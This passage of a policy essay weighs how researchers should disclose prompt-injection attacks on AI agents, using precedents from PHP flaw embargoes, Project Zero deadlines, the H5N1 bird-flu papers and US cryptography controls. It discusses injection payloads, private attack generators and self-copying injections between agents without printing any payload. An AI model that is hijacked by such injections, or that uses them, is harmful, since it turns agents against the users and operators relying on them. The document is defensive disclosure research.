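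Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on how much it can do to protect others, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, such as a working exploit or signs of an attack to look for in its records. The group revisits the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start to use it, a public code change reveals it, or slow repairs put users at more risk.

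This plan is a form of tiered disclosure, and it is unusually clear about who gets what. Its order should limit the cumulative risk of a leak, because people who join late have less time to let something slip and the group is at its largest only briefly. The trouble over PHP came in the last days, when a plan like this would involve the most people, though governments telling organisations to go offline is not the same as a leak.

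OpenAI leaves the final decision on who hears about a vulnerability early to the software's maintainers. They know the software best, but they also have the least time, and judging whether a hosting company can keep a secret takes more than programming skill. OpenAI has asked for advice on the hardest parts of the design, which are how long the secrecy should last and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks.

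### How the five conditions apply

The PHP flaws met some of the five conditions for useful withholding better than an attack on agents would:

| Condition | The PHP flaws | An injection that works on several developers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| A fix exists and users can get it | Yes, once each operator installs it | Partly: developers can make the attack succeed less often, and operators can cut permissions |
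| Rediscovery is slow | No, a second team needed only weeks | Probably not, since testing an idea is cheap |
| The dangerous detail is separable | Yes, until the patch gave attackers something to study | Often not, because an explanation is enough to write another payload |
| Recipients don't leak | Nearly, for about two months | Harder, with several developers and their customers |
| Defenders who need the detail get it | Large providers did, while most site owners heard at the end | Developers would, but most operators would not |

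Withholding details of the PHP flaws was probably still right, even though a second team soon found them. The potential harm was enormous, and one group of maintainers could write the patch. The second team also happened to be on the defenders' side, which a researcher can't count on.

### What carries over to agents

Project Zero's new rule, which publishes flaws on a set date, suits agents surprisingly well. Publication used to depend on whether a flaw was fixed, and the team and the vendor often had to exchange several messages before they agreed. This was hardest to settle for code that runs on the vendor's own machines, and it is getting harder as vendors try measures other than patches, such as switching off part of a program. The problem is worse for injections, because a developer may have cut an attack's success rate from 8% to 1%, and a set date means nobody has to decide whether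 that counts as fixed.

Project Zero's rule for refusals is also useful. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that a problem the vendor doesn't treat as a security flaw needs no secrecy. Agent developers often refuse. Dahlman quotes a reply on the support forum of Cursor, the coding tool, that its agent can read files without confirmation "by design". OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour from its CVE policy and directs reports of them elsewhere, so such a flaw may get no CVE even if the company works on it. A vendor that calls a behaviour intended has a weak case for keeping it secret, and customers have good reason to know about it. The rule needs an exception for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, because the public would bear the harm from publishing them.

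Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws applies poorly to injection attacks on agents. It argues that publishing barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another way in. An injection payload, however, is usually the whole attack, and Project Zero itself notes that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work. If a disclosure deadline passes and the agent has not been fixed, the researcher should therefore publish the weakness, the measurements and any defence, but withhold the payload for longer. Whether to publish the explanation of how the attack works is harder to decide.

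Software timetables allow time for users to install a patch before the details are published. This wait is mostly unnecessary for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can update the model for every customer at once without releasing a patch for attackers to study. It still makes sense for the software around a model and for downloadable models, where old versions stay in use.

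Having several vendors is a bigger obstacle. Everyone who used PHP could install a patch from the same maintainers, but an injection that works on nine models needs up to nine separate repairs, some of which will come late or never. In the nearest precedent, Spectre and Meltdown, the embargo lasted most of a year. If embargoes on agents lasted that long, other people would probably find the same injections in the meantime. A common publication date for all vendors is better, provided that the researcher notifies them all on the same day.

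Sometimes a repair would break the product. Shephard (2026), who had reported several flaws to one open-source project, accepted that it could not fix one of them without breaking many badly configured systems. He thought the flaw was critical but found the project's decision understandable. Similarly, preventing an email agent from reading strangers' messages would protect it from their injections but leave it with little use. In such cases, keeping the flaw secret does not give developers time to prepare a repair, because they are not going to make one.

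Stanley's hope that a wider community would help applies only in part. Outsiders can work out and share safer settings, which operators often need first, but they can't retrain a closed model.

Operators could also benefit from early notices like those Project Zero began to test in 2025. Within a week of filing a report, the team announces which vendor and product it concerns, when it filed the report and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The notices are meant to alert companies that build on the affected software and will have to pass the fix on to their own users. Project Zero thinks attackers learn almost nothing from them, because all complex software has flaws. The same is true of agents, and a company that has connected one to its email could respond to a notice by limiting what the agent may send until the deadline has passed.

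## What does the gain-of-function dispute show?

In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to publish part of a finding and share the rest only with people who needed it. Biologists had no established channels for this, like the ones people who report software flaws can usually rely on. The board gave up the plan four months later, largely because nobody had found a way to do the sharing. Since then, US policy has concentrated on which experiments to fund and paid much less attention to what scientists publish.

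Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties. Most are routine, as van der Bruggen (2015) points out in *Gain-of-Function Debate*. The dispute is mainly about the few that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts.

### Two papers on bird flu

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. After 2006, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams to study whether the virus could evolve to spread between people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight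 of Mutant Bird Flu*, the panel that helped NIH choose its priorities looked closely at laboratory safety but hardly considered misuse.

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. A month later, couriers delivered both manuscripts to members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that NIH manages. On 21 November the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods and data. Approved scientists and health officials would receive those separately. The board had never recommended a restriction before. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) reprints a statement in which board members explained that it had been uncertain whether H5N1 could ever adapt to spread between mammals. They wanted to publicize the finding that it could, but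 let very few people learn how.

The journals agreed to consider this, but only if flu researchers and health authorities could get the full details some other way. The government said it was working on a system.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, mostly flu researchers, to look for a practical solution. They had to consider who would qualify for the details, which organisation would decide, how to send the material securely, and whether recipients worldwide would keep it confidential. They saw no way to settle these questions quickly under so many national and international laws, and they thought health authorities needed the findings soon. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, though a system for sharing restricted details might be useful in future.

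Some participants also argued that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had omitted, because the methods weren't new. This would count against redaction even if a perfect system for sharing existed. But it weakens the complaint about health authorities. If experts could fill in the gaps, so could many of the laboratories that monitor flu, and redaction would have hindered them less than people at the meeting feared.

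### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. In GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), board member Michael Imperiale says officials had originally led the board to expect a system for sharing the details with people who needed them, but now said that legal and security obstacles ruled one out. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), however, officials were still looking for a system. Either way, members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

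They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved a less dangerous virus, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on each side:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse Fouchier's paper soon? | No, because the virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as natural H5N1 |
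| Would the details help health authorities? | They might improve surveillance and decisions about vaccines | Not soon, because natural viruses may evolve differently and existing surveillance could not catch a fast-spreading strain in time |
| Would redaction damage international cooperation? | Yes, other countries might think the US was keeping useful information from them | Cooperation was essential, but not a sufficient reason to publish |

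The authors had supplied new information, including that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. This reassured some members but not David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. The majority also wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would let someone build a highly dangerous, airborne virus, but the board had no trusted tier of readers who could receive it.

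Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several colleagues said after the vote that they would still have chosen controlled access if it had been possible, so the vote doesn't show that the board preferred full publication to tiered release. Both sides asked the government to create a system for the next case. In November 2012 the board reported that there was still no option between open publication and severe restrictions such as classifying the research.

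Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, thought NIH officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they got. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his leaked letter, in which he said that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. He added that nobody who monitored H5N1 in the field came to say whether the details would help, and that the security briefing did not cover careless or rogue scientists. He revealed that Fouchier already had a further result that was not in the manuscript, and concluded that the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

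NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge of bias, saying that Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). But Osterholm's complaint about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on anyone's motives. NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board and funded some of its members' research. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending NIH had crossed his mind, though he said he voted according to his conscience.

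### How export rules penalised partial disclosure

Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while scientists share it openly. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to restrict their papers, they lost the exemption, and both US and Dutch controls applied. Before the March meeting, officials had to obtain special licences to let foreign experts read the manuscripts on paper and hand them back. The controls were meant to stop dangerous information from spreading, but they made it harder to share the papers with selected people than to publish them to everyone.

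The Dutch government still required a licence after the US board had approved publication. Fouchier first planned to submit his paper without one, which could have meant up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest, received the licence on 27 April 2012 and published in June.

Erasmus sued over the principle, arguing that the rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* covers the September 2013 ruling for the government. The court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the work was not basic research, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether the exemption applied. Fouchier replied that hundreds of papers a year on pathogens on the EU's list would now need permits. He also noted that the list left out H7N9, a newer bird flu that had killed 43 of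 the 135 people it was known to have infected.

In the summer of 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. The judges thought the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had received its licence. Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had advised on Dutch biosecurity policy, writes in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) that most people assumed scientists still needed a licence, and that anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to do so before applying. Few researchers will postpone a paper for years to clarify the law, so the question could stay open for a long time.

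### From publication to funding

In 2007, the board had recommended that scientists report risky projects at the start, but they had resisted the extra procedures. The H5N1 dispute led the government to release a policy during the March 2012 meeting that required its agencies to identify and monitor such projects.

The debate then moved from misuse to accidents. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax and a dangerous flu strain, and staff discovered forgotten samples of live smallpox. Withholding a paper can't stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it, so fear of accidents gave officials a reason to intervene before the experiment. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the first three of these steps:

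| Year | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new funding for some experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were affected |
| 2017 | Review framework | Let agencies fund work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens after a special review |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Merged those reviews with the rules for other research open to misuse, and covered more pathogens |
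| 2025 | Executive order | Suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a new policy within 120 days |
| 2026 | New policy | Banned federal funding for such research |

Only the health department set up a review under the 2017 framework. It didn't publish its assessments or reveal how many proposals researchers had withdrawn, because it thought confidentiality allowed more candid discussion. That may be true, but confidentiality also left outsiders unable to judge the quality of the reviews. The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that same month the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered officials to replace it.

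### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror images of life's usual molecules
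- disrupting helpful immune responses or vaccines
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". These can include an information hazard, so what other people might learn from an experiment can count against funding it.

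Research that might lead to one of the outcomes needs a review before it gets federal money. The scientist and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits, and a single independent body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The body must name its members, confirm they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared their work fell outside the rules.

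These are improvements on the 2012 board, which NIH managed while funding the research under review. But the new body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up and make the final decision, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts.

The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The exemption covers software that designs new biological agents, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make one. This is sensible if the main worry is an accident, since a computer model can't infect anyone. It makes less sense if the worry is misuse, because federal money could pay for the design of an agent that it could not pay anyone to make, and the policy does little to control who reads the design.

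The policy has only one short paragraph on publication. If a journal asks, authors should describe their precautions and the review their work received. Journals "should consider" setting up their own reviews, and editors "could consider" examining some papers more strictly. Researchers on an approved project may also have to warn publishers before submitting a manuscript. Fourteen years after the board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings, the policy doesn't create one.

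### Do vague rules stop useful work?

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports two experts' views on the new US rules for high-risk pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the rules could turn out to be too permissive or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, expects them to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

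The wording supports their concern. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is banned, while one that experts would expect to produce it with a "non-trivial likelihood" only needs a review. Scientists have to judge in advance which description fits and sign a statement to that effect. They can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report a banned result they didn't anticipate, so a cautious scientist might well choose another topic.

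The suspensions under the 2025 order show how widely officials can apply such a definition. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis. NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is an odd disease to dominate a list of potential catastrophes, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. About 40 projects were due to remain suspended until agencies issued their guidance and the new review system was running.

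Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had tried to narrow the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH says that these staff had no authority to decide which projects were dangerous, and that its deputy director ordered them to submit every project that might qualify. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many projects were dangerous. But the pause, which was meant to be temporary, had already lasted over a year when the policy came out.

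Supporters of a ban argue that an accident or an attack could kill people worldwide who never agreed to the risk. Some also argue that the experiments have not led to vaccines or treatments, and that safer methods could answer many of the same questions. Scientists who defend the experiments reply that viruses will keep mutating anyway, and that only a direct test can prove that a natural virus could become able to cause a pandemic. Data on laboratory accidents are too limited to settle the dispute with numbers.

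The case for banning a few experiments seems strong, because even a small chance of a pandemic is a very large expected harm, but this doesn't justify a definition that covers every pathogen. The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2025 that a broad definition catches harmless research, while a narrow one may have little effect. The new policy also mostly leaves privately funded work alone, although one estimate puts a quarter of US research on human pathogens in the private sector. A ban could push some projects into the private sector or abroad.

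### Would secrecy have worked for H5N1?

The original plan for the bird flu papers met few of the five conditions for useful withholding. No fix was on the way, since the available vaccines and drugs could not have coped with a widespread outbreak. Two teams had reached similar results by different methods at about the same time, so other scientists would probably have followed. Attackers may have been much further behind, but nobody had evidence either way. Experts disagreed about whether the dangerous details could be separated from the rest. Nobody knows whether recipients would have leaked the details, because none received them under the plan. The clearest failure was that defenders could not get what they needed.

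In its November 2012 report, the board proposed four signs that a flu finding may need restricted release: the experiment has produced a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and misuse would take little further information or expertise. These signs concern how much damage a finding could do, but not how long it would stay secret or whether the right people could still use it. A finding can therefore show all four and still be a bad candidate for withholding.

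The third sign also seems to contradict the first of the five conditions. The board treats the lack of a countermeasure as a reason for secrecy, while the condition requires a fix before the embargo ends. Both can be right if someone uses the period of secrecy to build a defence. The board accepted part of this when it suggested delaying some findings until countermeasures were widely available.

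### Should agent researchers face review before the experiment?

Almost everyone involved in the H5N1 case thought the review came too late. Relman said nobody wanted to discuss such issues "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By then the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his work at a conference, and two teams' careers depended on publication. In an earlier review, reviewers could have asked whether a safer experiment would answer the same question.

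The argument is weaker for research on AI agents. Making a dangerous virus is risky even if nobody publishes anything, whereas most prompt injections do no harm while they stay in a test environment. A government can influence virologists because they need its grants, but agent research is cheap, and someone with a laptop can write and test an injection in an afternoon without asking anyone. By the end of a 90-day review, which is as long as Project Zero's old embargo, the developer may also have replaced the model.

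A broad definition would do the same damage here as in biology. Rules for any research that "makes agents easier to manipulate" would cover nearly all security testing, including the tests developers use to repair their models. Basing review requirements on what a team plans to make would be more practical. An attack generator, a large dataset of working attacks or an injection that copies itself between agents could do damage if it escaped, even if nobody published a paper. Each therefore deserves some thought beforehand, while a single payload against one product usually doesn't.

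An early review can't replace a later one. Fouchier had helped advise on a Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity and used it when he started the project, yet his team was surprised by how well the experiment worked. Van der Bruggen and his colleagues at the Dutch academy of sciences therefore recommended considering misuse at the funding stage and again throughout each project. They also proposed a permanent independent committee that scientists could consult. The government rejected the committee because it thought its own offices had enough expertise. Such a committee would suit agent research better than a formal licence because it could answer quickly when, say, an attack meant for one product turned out to work on nine models.

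Agent researchers can most usefully arrange the disclosure tiers before collecting attacks. Gray Swan's organisers already knew some of their recipients when the attacks came in, because they had written the contest's scenarios with them. The NSABB had to create its trusted tier after two finished papers had arrived, while the journals waited and export law applied to every copy. A team that starts collecting attacks without knowing who could receive them may face the same choice as the board did between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

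## What does the history of cryptography controls show?

From the 1970s to 2000, the United States controlled cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, in two ways that people often confuse. One was a review of research papers before publication, which ended up voluntary and fairly mild. The other was export licensing for products, which weakened encryption for ordinary users and left flaws that attackers could still exploit in 2015. Export law still matters to agent researchers because publishing a finding to everyone can be legally simpler than sending it to a few foreigners.

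### Warnings to authors

Until the 1970s, governments did almost all advanced work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical version, RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

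In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, an engineers' association about to hold a symposium on encryption research, that publishing papers on the subject could break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA denied any part in the letter, and *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee also found that Meyer had acted on his own.

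Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes the effect at Stanford. The university's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if he lost in court, Stanford couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, so Hellman spoke for them while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

Hellman had tried to avoid this conflict by asking NSA staff which topics to leave alone, but they wouldn't tell him. A list of sensitive topics might have shown other people where to look. But researchers can't avoid sensitive topics if nobody will tell them what those are, and the same problem arises when AI developers grade jailbreaks by rubrics that researchers can't see.

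Officials also used patent law. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, not to tell anyone outside the federal government how his new encryption device worked. It withdrew the order that June, after protests. In January 1987 it imposed a similar order on Shamir and two Israeli colleagues at the request of the US Army. They had already presented the work at universities on three continents and at two large conferences. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that officials dropped the order within two days of hearing from American computer scientists, and that Shamir believed the NSA had helped. The Army's reviewers apparently didn't know that the work was already public, though the NSA's experts did. Anyone who decides what to withhold needs to know the field well enough to recognize what is already public.

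### The NSA's review of proposals and papers

From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, let the National Security Agency (NSA) comment on cryptography proposals. The NSA approved an early proposal from Rivest, who used the grant to develop RSA. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA complained in an internal history that the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA's reviewers were the most expert available, but they couldn't predict the result from the plan.

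In 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the NSF that openly publishing the likely results of research newly proposed by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would then classify his results. The NSF gave him a grant that December, but required him to report any result that might need classifying and withhold it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT thought these terms were unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms.

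Inman also wanted a law to restrict publication, but Congress had no interest in one. He turned to a voluntary system instead, and the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to design it. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they felt unable to assess the need for secrecy. None of them had obtained a security clearance for the task. In early 1981 they proposed a trial on these terms:

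- Authors could send the NSA a paper at the same time as they submitted it to a journal.
- The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

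Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought a voluntary system could become compulsory, and that businesses without good encryption endangered the country more than published research did. Landau adds in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Davida cited a Justice Department memo on the arms export rules. The department's lawyers thought the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they made private researchers get permission before disclosing their ideas.

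Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and had concerns about two, while Landau reports 35 papers and minor changes to two. By 1988 the total had passed 500, and the NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work at its request. A panel convened by the ACM (1994), an association of computer scientists, found no long-term chilling effect. Inman later recalled that the system fell apart after a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied, but the ACM panel described it as still running in 1994.

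These numbers show that the review was mild, but outsiders can't tell how much harm, if any, the changes prevented. The NSA worried that a voluntary system would miss a "blockbuster" paper. The review did give the NSA an early look at its competitors' research, which may have been the main benefit.

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency that understood all the papers. Agent research is much larger and has no single expert reviewer. But the arrangement's terms are worth copying. The review ran alongside the journal's own, so it needn't delay a paper. Authors could expect reasons and had someone to appeal to, while researchers who report jailbreaks to AI developers today often have neither.

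### Differential cryptanalysis

The most successful secret of the period was a method of attack. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, after a bank asked it to protect the messages sent by cash machines, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds with a secret key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, describes how his team at IBM had protected it against a technique that outsiders didn't yet know, called differential cryptanalysis. The attack works like this:

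1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way.
2. Each round mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can therefore predict how the difference will probably change in the next round, without knowing the key.
3. If the difference between the two encrypted messages matches the prediction after the last round, the pair gives away some information about the key. With enough such pairs, the attacker can work out the whole key.

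IBM's team chose the tables that do the scrambling so that predictable patterns would be very unlikely to survive all 16 rounds. An attacker would need the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which made the attack impractical. The government published the whole algorithm, but after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for choosing those tables secret, because explaining them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers.

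Outsiders took more than a decade to rediscover the method. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Shamir and Eli Biham then published a full account. If rediscovery typically took sixteen years, the daily rediscovery rate λ would be about 0.0002, less than a tenth of the rate Herr and colleagues' data imply for Android.

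Another secret from the same years didn't last nearly as long. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out public-key cryptography in 1973 and 1974. Diffie and Hellman published the same idea in 1976, as Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. GCHQ admitted its discovery only in 1997, so for two decades it was hiding little more than the fact that it had been first. Both secrets came from small groups of disciplined experts in the same field, so a field's average rediscovery rate may be a poor guide to a particular finding. Public-key cryptography solved a problem that businesses were starting to have, which probably made others more likely to look for it. Many people have similar reasons to look for ways to hijack popular agents.

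### Who gained from the silence?

DES users gained protection against an attack that most of their enemies had never heard of, and the NSA kept an advantage over other countries. People who designed other ciphers lost out, as did their customers. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, note that later designers had relied on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. One of those designers was Ralph Merkle, who had been one of the two students on stage with Hellman. In 1989, by then at Xerox, he presented several new designs and remarked that it would have been better if the reasons for the DES tables were public. He needed that information himself, because Biham and Shamir went on to apply differential cryptanalysis to two of his designs.

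The NSA's silence also made people distrust it. Many suspected that the secret design rules hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the agency read messages. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to explain that the rules had hidden a strength. But the NSA had wanted a weaker cipher in one respect. Declassified documents show that it pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Inman had publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. People who can't see what is being withheld have trouble telling whether the secrecy protects them or the person keeping the secret.

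OpenAI is in a similar position with GPT-Red, its private attack generator. OpenAI trains its own models on the attacks, while other developers have to discover them on their own. The history of DES suggests that this can protect one company's users for a long time while leaving other companies' users exposed. OpenAI could prevent much of that exposure by sharing the attacks with other leading developers, since there are few of them and it already exchanges jailbreaks with several through the Frontier Model Forum.

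### Export-grade encryption

The US government classed encryption products as munitions. A company needed a separate licence for each customer abroad, and approval could take months. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer, which became known as export-grade. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) estimate that a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, while a 56-bit key would take about 65,000 times as much work.

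The rules also affected Americans, because a typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to maintain. The NSA disputed this in a letter that the journalist Abernathy published in *The NSA Papers* (1992). It said that it knew of no US firm that the export laws had stopped from making or using encryption at home, and that it approved more than 90% of the encryption licences the State Department referred to it. The approval rate leaves out products that companies weakened or abandoned before applying, so it is compatible with Diffie and Landau's account.

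Philip Zimmermann showed how hard the controls were to enforce when he wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for more than a year, and the case ended without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government never challenged the implied claim that the book was protected speech, but it maintained that export controls covered the same code in electronic form.

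Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction. He wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm electronically, and he sued rather than apply for a licence. He won in a district court and then in an appeals court, both times on free-speech grounds. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the panel met, the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The case therefore produced no binding appeals ruling on whether export controls on published code are constitutional. The Dutch case over H5N1 also ended without an answer to its main question.

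By then a panel of the National Research Council had concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, so officials couldn't easily dismiss them as uninformed. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in 1996, allowed freer export of 56-bit products in 1998, and largely stopped basing export restrictions on key length in January 2000. Online commerce had created a large demand for encryption, and foreign companies were ready to meet it. Programmers abroad could also add strong encryption to open-source software, whatever American companies were allowed to sell.

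### FREAK and Logjam

To comply with export rules, engineers had built weak, "export-grade" encryption options into the protocol that secures web connections. Many servers still supported these options after 2000, when the rules no longer required them. This looked harmless because modern browsers wouldn't request them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on how to encrypt their traffic. An attacker between them could change the browser's request to one for export-grade encryption, and the server would reply with a short key. Because of a programming error, some browsers accepted that key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post, reports that 36.7% of 14 million sites with trusted certificates still supported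 the weak keys, including those of the White House and the NSA.

Logjam followed in May. Its discoverers, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describe it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019). The attack exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it affected every popular browser. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides calculate a shared key from a public prime number. Many servers used the same few export-grade primes. After about a week of computing on one prime, an attacker could break the encryption on connections to every server that used it. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable (*The problem of popular primes*, 2016).

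An online election in the Australian state of New South Wales was also at risk. The voting site loaded code from an outside server that still accepted export-grade keys. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains that an attacker who knew of Logjam before its announcement could have interfered with any voter's session.

Publicizing FREAK quickly reduced support for the weak keys it exploited, from 36.7% of trusted sites to 6.5% in a week, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). Server operators could protect themselves by changing a setting, so they benefited from hearing at once. A few never changed it, and *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) still found export-grade ciphers among the sites with the worst security.

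For agents, this history is a reason not to put *defences* into tiers. If a developer gave vetted customers a strong injection filter and everyone else a weaker one, so that attackers couldn't study the better version, most users would be less safe. If both versions stayed in the same product, attackers might also find a way to switch the strong one off.

### When sharing is legally harder than publishing

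Xerox circulated Merkle's 1989 paper for months without conditions, then refused to let him submit it to a journal. The programmer Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, wrote that he had heard the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Gilmore posted his copy online and offered to sell paper copies to anyone for $10. He argued that because anyone could buy the paper, it counted as published information and was exempt from export controls.

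The rules have changed since 1989, but US law still has such an exemption. The Commerce Department's export rules generally don't apply to information that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. They also exempt a manuscript that an author sends to editors or reviewers abroad and intends to make public if it is accepted. A payload that a researcher sends only to vetted recipients doesn't qualify, because the limit on who can receive it means it doesn't count as published. The H5N1 papers lost their exemption in this way. Showing controlled source code or technical know-how to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country.

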